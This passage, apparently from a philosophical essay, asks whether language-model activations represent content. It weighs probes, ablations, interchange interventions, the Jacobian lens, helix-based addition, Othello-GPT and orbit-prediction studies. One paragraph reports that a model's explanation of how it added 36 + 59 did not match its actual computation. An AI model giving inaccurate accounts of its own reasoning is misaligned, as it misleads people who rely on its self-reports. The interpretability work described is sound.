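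Rhee also objects that a causal history running through text doesn't explain how a model's weights and activations use what it learned. This seems right, and only a closer look at the activations could provide that explanation. For example, an activation that occurred for both "Paris" and "the French capital", but not when a text was about Paris, Texas, would track the city rather than the spelling. It could still represent how people write about the city, because text about Paris, France, differs from text about Paris, Texas, in many other ways.

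## Reading content out of activations and changing it

To find out what an activation tracks, researchers train small models called probes to predict properties of the input from that activation. They also intervene by changing an activation and measuring the effects downstream. Neither method includes an account of what it takes to represent something, so Harding took three criteria from philosophy and worked out how probes and interventions could test them.

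### Information, use and misrepresentation

In one of Harding's toy examples, the language model BERT is trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher explains that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that something inside BERT can represent a word as a verb, and can do so wrongly.

Harding divides the network at the activation. The upstream layers compute the activation from the input, and the downstream layers compute the output from the activation. The activations that a network produces during a task represent a property, such as part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

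- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

The information criterion comes from the weak form of the information view that Shea adopts, in which a correlation is enough. The use and misrepresentation criteria come from the use-and-history view, and Harding explains both with Shea's account of success and failure at a task. The activation for "waltzes" is incorrect if it leads the downstream layers to treat the word as a verb when it is a noun, which will usually make BERT's judgment worse. This can happen because the upstream layers malfunctioned or because the sentence is unlike the ones BERT learned from. Philosophers such as Karen Neander would usually deny that the second cause, an unhelpful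 environment, is enough for misrepresentation.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Supporters of different theories can adapt them, including those who, like Block, think a symbol's role contributes to its meaning. A network's task is easier to identify than a brain's, because engineers train the network on a stated objective. But they usually train language models in several stages with different objectives, so it may be unclear which objective determines what counts as an error.

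Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions and objects to tying representation too closely to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. This shows that a representation need not bring success, but we still need a standard of correctness to say that the map was right and the traveller misused it.

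*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives a test for each criterion. A successful probe is evidence that the activation carries the information. If removing the information makes the network worse at its task, that is evidence that the network uses it. If moving the activation towards the correct value improves the network's performance, that is evidence of misrepresentation. In Harding's example, a researcher would shift the activation for "waltzes" from verb to noun and check whether BERT then accepted the sentence.

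### A linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For an activation with two numbers, its score is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

where

- h₁ and h₂ are the numbers in the activation
- w₁ and w₂ are the probe's weights
- b is a constant.

Suppose that a score above zero means that the subject of a sentence is plural. Training might start with both weights at 1 and b at 0, which gives every activation below a positive score and so labels every subject plural. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Weights of 1 and −1 give the right answer for all four:

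| Subject | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The dogs" | (3, 1) | 2 | Plural |
| "Two ships" | (2, 0) | 2 | Plural |
| "The dog" | (1, 2) | −1 | Singular |
| "A ship" | (0, 1) | −1 | Singular |

The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. Training changes only the probe, so the network stays the same throughout.

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. But mutual information alone can't distinguish a useful activation from an arbitrary code. *Conditional probing* (2021) observes that a code giving every sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do. Yet nobody could tell from the numbers which sentences have plural subjects without a list matching each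 number to its sentence. A linear probe therefore tests how the information is encoded as well as whether it is present.

Restricting the format also creates a kind of error. For example, no linear probe can always tell whether two binary digits, like those that enter Block's adder, are different. The best one gets three of the four cases right. Baker and colleagues suggest that errors that even the best permitted decoder must make may count as misrepresentations. It seems odd to attribute these errors to the activation, though, since an EXCLUSIVE-OR gate could classify all four cases correctly.

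### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, such as 3 for "dog" and 7 for "ship", and trains a second probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. If the second probe predicts random labels about as well as the first predicts parts of speech, we learn little about the network from the first probe's success.

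Even a probe that passes this check may have found something the network never uses. In the example above, the next layer might respond only to the sum of the two numbers, while the probe relies on their difference. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) arranged the training data so that a linguistic property couldn't help a model with its task, and probes still recovered the property reliably. In an artificial test, models even encoded properties distributed as random noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing.

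A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, has a related weakness. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers label each direction based on the text that activates it, often using another language model to propose and score the labels. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the method to transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, with randomly set weights. The labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. One likely explanation is that even random layers preserve some of the regularities in text. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to represent anything.

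### Removing a property

The obvious way to test for use is to remove the property and see whether the network does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by repeatedly finding directions that a linear probe could use and deleting them from the activations. In the two-number example, a researcher can delete the difference by replacing both numbers with their average:

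| Subject | Before | After | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The dogs" | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| "Two ships" | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| "The dog" | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| "A ship" | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

If the next layer uses the difference to select "are" or "is", it can no longer do so. If it uses only the sum, its output does not change for any subject, and the probe found information that the layer does not use.

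The example also shows how a removal can be incomplete. After the change, the plural subjects have whole numbers and the singular ones have halves, so a more complicated reader could still tell them apart. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which the removal damages other properties and the network does worse as a result. It adds that earlier critics tested whether further training could teach a model to use what was left. Someone explaining the model as it is needs to know whether it already uses that information.

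### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than a drop in performance. The researcher starts with an algorithm the network might be following, replaces part of the network's activation on one input with the same part of its activation on another, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed that algorithm.

The method is easiest to follow on a task about two pairs of items. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A possible algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. To test whether part of an activation records the result for the first pair, the researcher does the following:

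1. Run the network on a base input, such as A A B B. Both pairs match, so the output is "yes".
2. Run it on a source input, such as A C D E. Neither pair matches, so the output is again "yes". Save the part of the activation that is supposed to record the result for the first pair.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that part of the activation with the saved one. Let the later layers continue as usual.
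4. Work out what the algorithm would do. The first pair now counts as not matching and the second still counts as matching, so the answer should be "no".
5. Compare this with the network's output.

Neither original run gives "no", so the network can't pass by repeating one of its earlier answers. Researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy.

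This experiment tests the correspondence condition. The researcher interprets the altered activation, applies the algorithm's next step to its content, and checks whether the network's output matches the result. The test also partly meets Chalmers's demand that a system must follow the rules even from combinations of states that don't actually occur, because the altered activation may be one that no input would produce.

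### Matching any network to any algorithm

The researcher still has to decide which part of the activation to swap. The relevant quantity may be spread over several numbers, like the difference the probe found. In that case, the researcher can rewrite the activation as a sum and a difference, swap only the difference, and convert the result back. If the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 2), the new activation has the base's sum of 4 and the source's difference of −1, which gives (1.5, 2.5). This rewriting is a linear map, and researchers commonly have a computer search for the map that gives the highest accuracy.

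In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under some fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every possible output has some activation that would produce it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activation, look up what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that leads to that answer. The map itself supplies the algorithm, much as the interpreter does in Putnam's construction for a rock.

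The proof only shows that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to find one by training. On the task with two pairs, accuracy with linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With complicated maps, the fall disappeared. A complicated map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

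They then turned to language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the order in which the two names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, but complicated maps could match the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect even on untrained models, but it would be absurd to conclude that their random weights contain an algorithm for the task.

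Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because restricting the maps also has a drawback. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule, but they suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the information is stored linearly, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps followed the largest model's progress during training much more closely than nonlinear maps did, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

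Testing a map on new cases is probably more useful than restricting its form. The complicated map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. An interpretation that works only for names used in training is like one that someone has to rewrite for each new sum. This test isn't decisive either, because the complicated maps did work on new sentences with names from training, and Sutter and colleagues can't yet explain why.

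### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a different way to find content. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for directions in Claude's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change.

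For each layer ℓ, they compute

J(ℓ) = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where

- h(ℓ, t) is the activation in layer ℓ at position t in the text
- h(final, t′) is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one
- the fraction measures how much a tiny change in the earlier activation alters the later one
- the average is over positions and 1,000 texts.

The model has a fixed table that turns its last activation into a score for every word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. Multiplying that table by J(ℓ) gives one direction per word, called a lens vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and raising the first by 1 would raise the score for "Spanish" by 2 in one text and by 4 in another, while changing the second has no effect. Averaged over these two texts, the lens vector for "Spanish" would be (3, 0). If the lens vector for "French" is (0, 3), an activation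 of (2, 0.5) scores 6 for "Spanish" and 1.5 for "French". The averaging matters because an activation may raise a word's score in one text for reasons specific to that text.

The researchers can also use the vectors to change the activation's content. To swap "Spanish" for "French", they exchange the amounts of the two vectors in the activation, which here gives (0.5, 2). The rest of the activation stays the same.

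At any one point, about 25 lens vectors are noticeably active, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Their median share of the activation pattern for a particular concept is 6–7%. This small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model says. When Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping only the lens part of the pattern put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remaining part.

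Swaps also affect steps that the model never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears among the top lens readings in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

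### A Spanish passage and a French swap

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model passages in Spanish, without naming the language, and set it four kinds of task. In each case they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question:

| Task | Is "Spanish" among the top lens words? | Result of the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Yes | "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
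| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Still "Yes" |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in all four conditions, so reading the activations alone would have given no reason to treat the tasks differently. The swap shows that the model uses the vector to name the language and answer questions about it, but not to continue the text. So whether a network uses a state can depend on the task, as Harding's criterion allows.

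The swap did not change the activations for the passage, so the model could still have got the language of its continuation from them. It could also have used them when naming the language, but there it followed the swapped vector. A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model read text with fixed-width lines and either continued it or gave the number of characters per line. When it continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the top lens words and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When it gave the count, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently tracks line length in some way that the lens does not pick up.

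### The tests on three views

How much these experiments prove depends on what one thinks a representation is:

| Test | Information view | Use-and-history view | Strict symbol-function view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A probe reads a property from an activation | Enough, if the probe hasn't memorised the answers | Shows only that the information is there to use | Not enough |
| Removing the property makes the network worse | Not needed | Evidence of use, if nothing else was damaged | Shows that the state has effects, but not that they fit its content |
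| A swap produces the predicted output | Not needed | Stronger evidence of use, but not of history | A direct test of the correspondence condition |
| Correcting an activation repairs a mistake | No account of the mistake | Evidence of misrepresentation | Evidence that the output depends on which symbol is present |

None of these tests directly examines a state's history in training. To show that training selected a state because it was useful, researchers would have to follow it through training and show that it helped. In the Spanish experiment, researchers altered an activation so that the model treated a Spanish passage as French. The altered activation fits Harding's description of an incorrect representation, but the researchers caused the error themselves. Repairing a mistake that the model makes on its own would be better evidence that its ordinary failures involve misrepresentation.

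The strict symbol-function view is the most demanding, and the best evidence for it comes from swapping one country for another in a model's activations. After "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. In terms of the correspondence condition, the later layers turn a state that stands for China into one that stands for Beijing, just as the operation "capital of" takes China to Beijing.

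But the swap worked unusually well for countries. Across countries, months, animals and number words, it produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Block's adder, by contrast, has to be right for every input. The failures tended to occur where the original word was only weakly present in the activation, so the swap may have missed the state the model was using. The method still has something in common with Block's advice to identify symbols by what they do, since it picks out each vector by its effects.

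### Objections to the lens

The method looks only for effects on words. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, a blog post mainly about whether the experiments bear on consciousness, objects that the lens measures how reportable a state is, so finding that its contents are reportable is no surprise. This is a fair objection to presenting reportability as a discovery. It is weaker against the spider result, because the researchers selected the vectors for their tendency to make the model say "spider" or "ant", but swapping them made it say "6". An older and simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring table directly to earlier layers, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that it finds much of the same structure.

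The paper's larger claim is that lens vectors form a shared "workspace" in the middle layers, with separate bands of layers before and after it. The blog post points out that the paper calls its own method for drawing the later boundary "somewhat post-hoc". The post also cites an outside analysis, though not an exact replication, that didn't find Sonnet 4.5's sharp bands in openly available models. The paper also says that the change is more gradual in some models. The blog post says the paper will probably never go through peer review, but *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes several rounds of questions that led to changes before publication. The swap results don't depend on whether "workspace" is the right word. A commenter on the blog post, who identifies as an AI researcher, makes a similar point and describes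 the finding as a small set of directions that hold intermediate results for many later steps to reuse.

A failed swap also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation, because the lens may miss it. The basic lens has one vector for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several pieces to write. Swaps of number words worked poorly, but the model could still be representing the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may calculate with small numbers somewhere that the lens doesn't reach, or that it may use vectors that don't line up with the ones for the words "two" and "three".

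## Do networks transform activations in step with their content?

Swaps of number words in Claude's activations worked poorly, perhaps because Claude calculates with numbers that the Jacobian lens doesn't find. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the numbers that three smaller language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, calculate with. They concluded that the models store numbers partly as angles and add them in a way much like turning a dial. If they are right, we can apply the correspondence condition to a network that does the same job as Block's adder.

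### Adding with a dial

The idea comes from 2023 work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who studied a tiny network that had learned modular addition. In modular addition only the remainder counts, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Other researchers later named the network's method the "Clock" algorithm.

On a dial with ten marks, each step is 360° ÷ 10 = 36°, so 3 is at 108° and 4 is at 144°. Turning the dial through both angles brings it to 252°, the mark for 7. For 7 + 8, the angles are 252° and 288°, which add up to 540°. That is a full turn plus 180°, so the dial stops at the mark for 5, the last digit of 15.

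A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. To add two angles A and B, it could use the rules

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The stored pairs for 3 and 4 are (−0.309, 0.951) and (−0.809, 0.588). The first rule gives 0.250 − 0.559 = −0.309, and the second gives −0.769 − 0.182 = −0.951. The pair (−0.309, −0.951) corresponds to the angle 252°, so the answer is again 7.

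In the correspondence condition, the interpretation I maps each angle to a digit, the transformation t adds the angles, and the operation f adds the digits and keeps the remainder after division by ten. In this example, adding the angles and then interpreting the result gives 7, and so does interpreting the angles first and then applying f. The two results agree for every other pair of digits as well.

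A single dial gives only the last digit of a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found dials with four periods, meaning that they return to the start after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also found a component that grows roughly in a straight line with the number. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. In an ideal version, 36 + 59 works like this:

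| Component | 36 | 59 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial with period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Dial with period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Dial with period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Dial with period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 |

A perfectly precise network would need only the line. But neighbouring numbers are close together on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the dial with period 2, 95 and 94 are on opposite sides. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use dials for accuracy, as people use decimal digits instead of slide rules.

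### Tests of the helix

The three models tried all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activation for the first number in a sum with its activation for a different number, and measured how much the score for the new answer rose. They repeated this with only the part of the activation that their helix formula predicted:

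| What they inserted | Largest rise in the score of the new answer |
| --- | --- |
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| A general-purpose summary of the same size | 6.13 |
| A polynomial (the number, its square, its cube and so on) | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. This check matters because a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Deleting the helix from GPT-J's activations hurt its performance about as much as deleting the whole activation. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix, so the models may also store numbers in other ways.

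GPT-J seems to compute the sum in three stages. Parts of layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer. At some layers, the nine-part helix for the sum accounted for the activation at that last position better than a general-purpose summary with 27 parts.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the network multiplies the sines and cosines. They know the input and output helices, but not exactly how the network turns the inputs into the output. Other researchers had found that some small networks do modular addition by a different method, which they called "Pizza". So we can be more confident that GPT-J's activations stay in step with addition than that the model follows the two rules above.

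The dials also allow more than one interpretation. Suppose we read the period-10 dial backwards, so that the mark for 3 stands for 7, the mark for 4 stands for 6, and the mark for 7 stands for 3. The sum is still right, because 7 + 6 ends in 3. As with the three-state counter, something outside the arithmetic has to rule this reading out. The obvious candidate is the connection between the angles and the numerals in the text.

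An angle can vary continuously, and it matches its number by its position, not by a convention like the one that pairs '10' with two in binary. Activations can therefore meet the correspondence condition without separate, digit-like parts. Supporters of the strict symbol-function view can still call an angle a symbol because of what later layers do with it, but they would have to drop the requirement that symbols come in sharply separate types.

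### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic using many individual neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of some possible answers, rather than by following a general method or memorising all the answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It contributes to the answer to 226 − 68, which is 158.

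Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers from 155 to 165. None of the three picks out 158, but it is the only number they all favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to give correct answers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted a pattern the researchers could recognise.

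The phrase recalls Block's "bag of tricks", his term for programs like Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA. One version imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. A similar program convinced five of ten judges in a 1991 contest that it was human. ELIZA used whichever key word ranked highest on its list, whereas the arithmetic neurons combine to support an answer that none of them would produce alone.

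The bag of heuristics and the helix may be partly the same mechanism. A dial with period 10 would allow a neuron to favour answers ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced those inputs with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its performance. No single neuron adds, just as the AND gate in Block's adder doesn't add by itself. The correspondence condition requires only that the neurons together turn representations of two numbers into a representation of their sum.

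Nikankin and colleagues did find some evidence against a single general method: about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. A person who understands subtraction as the reverse of addition can use what she knows about one for the other, and the models may do this less than the picture of a dial suggests.

### How close the match has to be

Block's condition must hold for every possible input, and none of these models meets it exactly. Of the 10,000 sums, Llama3.1-8B got 200 wrong, GPT-J 1,950 and Pythia-6.9B 2,280. Block's adder stops being an adder when an inclusive-or gate is put into it, which makes it wrong for one sum in four, and Pythia-6.9B's error rate of 22.8% is only slightly lower.

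The altered adder, however, does exactly what its gates are built to do, and '11' is the right output for that circuit. A short rule other than addition describes all its behavior. Nobody has found such a rule for GPT-J's outputs, and the best description of its activations includes the sum. It therefore makes more sense to say that GPT-J makes mistakes in addition than that it correctly computes some other function.

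We can also apply the condition to individual steps. When GPT-J gives a wrong answer, it might have built the wrong helix, or it might have built the right helix and lost the answer in the later layers. In the second case, it transformed the numbers correctly and failed only at the final reading. We can distinguish the two cases by experimenting on the activations, but not by measuring accuracy alone.

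Cummins required only that an adding machine *normally* show the sum, which allows for breakdowns. The models' errors aren't random, though, because all three models do worse with larger numbers. But people also make more mistakes with larger numbers, and we still count them as adding. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, since the straight-line component breaks sharply at 100. An interpretation that fits sums up to 99 might need changing for larger sums.

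It seems best to treat the match as a matter of degree and to ask how well an interpretation predicts new answers and the effects of new interventions, compared with rival interpretations. Even this does not give a simple ranking, because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, although Llama3.1-8B was by far the most accurate. The structural view can easily accept differences of degree, but the strict symbol-function view needs a cut-off below which a state is not a symbol, and no percentage is an obvious choice.

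A model's explanation of how it adds is not reliable evidence of how it does so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models calculated 36 + 59 and found that the model's explanation did not match the computation. Dehaene and Naccache summarise this work as showing that what a model reports has little to do with how it got the result. They compare this to people sincerely giving false accounts of their own mental processes. So a model can report carrying the one without containing anything that stands for a carried one. Its false report also doesn't show that the calculation lacks representations, since people still think even when they are wrong about how they do it.

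### The Othello board

In board games, the correct transformation is also easy to state. The rules of Othello determine how each move changes the board, so if a network represents the board, its activations should change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how researchers trained probes on Othello-GPT's activations to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

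Later work complicated the result. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that probes gave different results depending on whether the pieces were labelled by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A 2024 forum post argued that the network had learned a bag of heuristics rather than one coherent model of the game.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, then asked what networks trained on Othello do when they have to learn something new. They invented small tasks in which every board had the label 0 or 1 at random, and trained each network a little further on 100 examples. If the network relies on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer. Lists that lead to different boards should usually get independent answers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what an uninformative network would get:

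| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning the game didn't help the transformer on either measure. Four other kinds of network improved on the first measure but got worse on the second. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

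This doesn't contradict the probes' success, because a network may not use everything a probe can recover. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board state when it learns a new task.

A simpler task from the same study suggests that it would not be enough for a network to represent only the legal moves. A walker moves left or right along a line of five positions and can't step off either end. Both moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network might represent all three as "middle". But after a step left from "middle", the walker could be at 1, 2 or 3, and another step left is legal only from 2 or 3. No operation f takes "middle" and "left" to the right set of legal moves, so the correspondence condition fails. A network that reliably makes legal moves has to distinguish the three positions somewhere.

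Where a network represents the position depends on its design. A recurrent network summarises all earlier moves in a single state, so that state has to include the position. A transformer can recompute the position from all the moves at each step, so its final activation may need to encode only the legal moves. This could be why the transformer scored lower than the other networks on the walker task, although all of them nearly always made legal moves.

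### Orbits with and without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer on planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where

- m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies
- r is the distance between them
- G is a constant.

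The transformer learned from the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems and then predicted positions in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means that the predictions account for all the variation). The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet, using the true force for 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its force predictions elsewhere were poor.

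They also trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems, then used a computer to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The network clearly hadn't turned its knowledge of orbits into knowledge of forces. It is less clear that it followed a different law for each sample, because a computer search will find some formula even for predictions that are mostly noise. The researchers say only that the network behaves *as if* it used different laws.

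The failure may also have had a simpler cause. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original network received positions as labels for 7,000 separate intervals along each axis. The labels did not show which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of working out the force.

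Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions each network could use, and trained linear probes to read off the force or the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Best R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
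| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions cover too little of an orbit for a network to fit an ellipse well, so to predict the next position it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force. A network given a hundred positions can fit the ellipse and extend it. The networks given more past positions also made more accurate predictions.

So a network can fail to represent forces and still represent the orbit. One operation computes the next position from an ellipse and a position, and another computes it from two recent positions and a force. Activations could be in step with either. The probes show which quantity is easier to read from the activations, but Liu and colleagues did not change them to find out which quantity the networks use. They speculate that only a network with Newton's law would cope with situations unlike any in its training. That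 seems plausible, because a force law also covers objects that don't travel in ellipses.

### When the relation carries the content

So far, the vehicles have been single activations or parts of them. In a transformer, relations between activations can also be vehicles. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that this is possible because an operation called attention computes these relations and makes the results available to the rest of the network.

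For each word, attention produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key for each earlier word. It multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. Suppose that in "The cat sat" the query for "sat" is (1, 2), the key for "cat" is (1, 2) and the key for "The" is (2, −1). The score for "cat" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the score for "The" is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. If these are the only two words compared, the usual formula gives "cat" more than 99% of the weight. The information the network then adds to its activation for "sat" comes mostly from "cat".

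The high score might represent that the cat is the one that sat. Neither list of numbers represents this by itself, because the score depends on how well the two lists match. A recurrent network has no operation that compares activations this way, so Mallory thinks such relations can't carry content in recurrent networks.

Like Shea, Mallory distinguishes structural representation from analogue representation. The helix has analogue structure because nearby numbers have similar activations, but it is a structural representation only if some operation uses the distances between those activations. Maley rejects the distinction, but researchers can test Mallory's condition by checking whether any part of the network is sensitive to those distances. An experiment that swaps one activation at a time could easily miss content carried by the distances, or change it without the researchers noticing.

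### Would a systematic network be a symbol system?

To illustrate an argument for an internal language, Block noted that anybody who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this point against the neural networks of the time. They argued that thoughts are systematic because, like sentences, they have parts that can be rearranged. If a network had no such parts, its ability to think one of these thoughts would not explain its ability to think the other. If it had such parts and its processing depended on them, the network would be one way to build a symbol system, as a particular circuit is one way to build an adder. Block takes a similar view of networks that reason systematically.

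Some researchers reply that the parts don't have to do anything separately. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a network can combine the vectors for "Mary", "loves" and "John" into a single pattern that still depends on who loves whom. In his view, rules for symbols only approximate what the network does, as Newton's laws approximate the behavior of a quantum world. In 1990, David Chalmers trained a network to turn active sentences into passive ones by working directly on such compressed patterns, without first extracting the words.

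Recent evidence partly supports each side. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's activations, the capital, language and continent changed together, which suggests that the country is a separate part that later layers use. The helix is less like a string of symbols. Its period-10 dial gives the last digit, but its period-2 and period-5 dials don't correspond to any digit of a decimal numeral.

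Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a continuous system can behave like a symbolic one. They think the brain does this in conscious thought, and they see a possible sign of it in Claude. The activity that the Jacobian lens picks out is "spiky", mostly near zero with occasional large values, as they would expect if the network were imitating discrete symbols. When the evidence is ambiguous, the early layers represent the ambiguity, but the later layers quickly settle on one possibility. This second result is more persuasive, because spiky activity could still vary smoothly in strength whenever it occurs.

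This dispute matters most for explaining mistakes. If a network follows symbolic rules exactly, we need its lower-level details only when something breaks, but if it follows them roughly, as GPT-J seems to do with addition, we need those details to explain many of its ordinary answers.

### What follows about belief

If a network passed all these tests and its activations represented numbers, boards or cities, we would be justified in explaining and predicting its outputs partly in terms of those contents. This would not show that the network believes anything. A model that continues a story in which a child thinks that 3 + 4 is 8 may have to represent the false sum, but it need not believe it.

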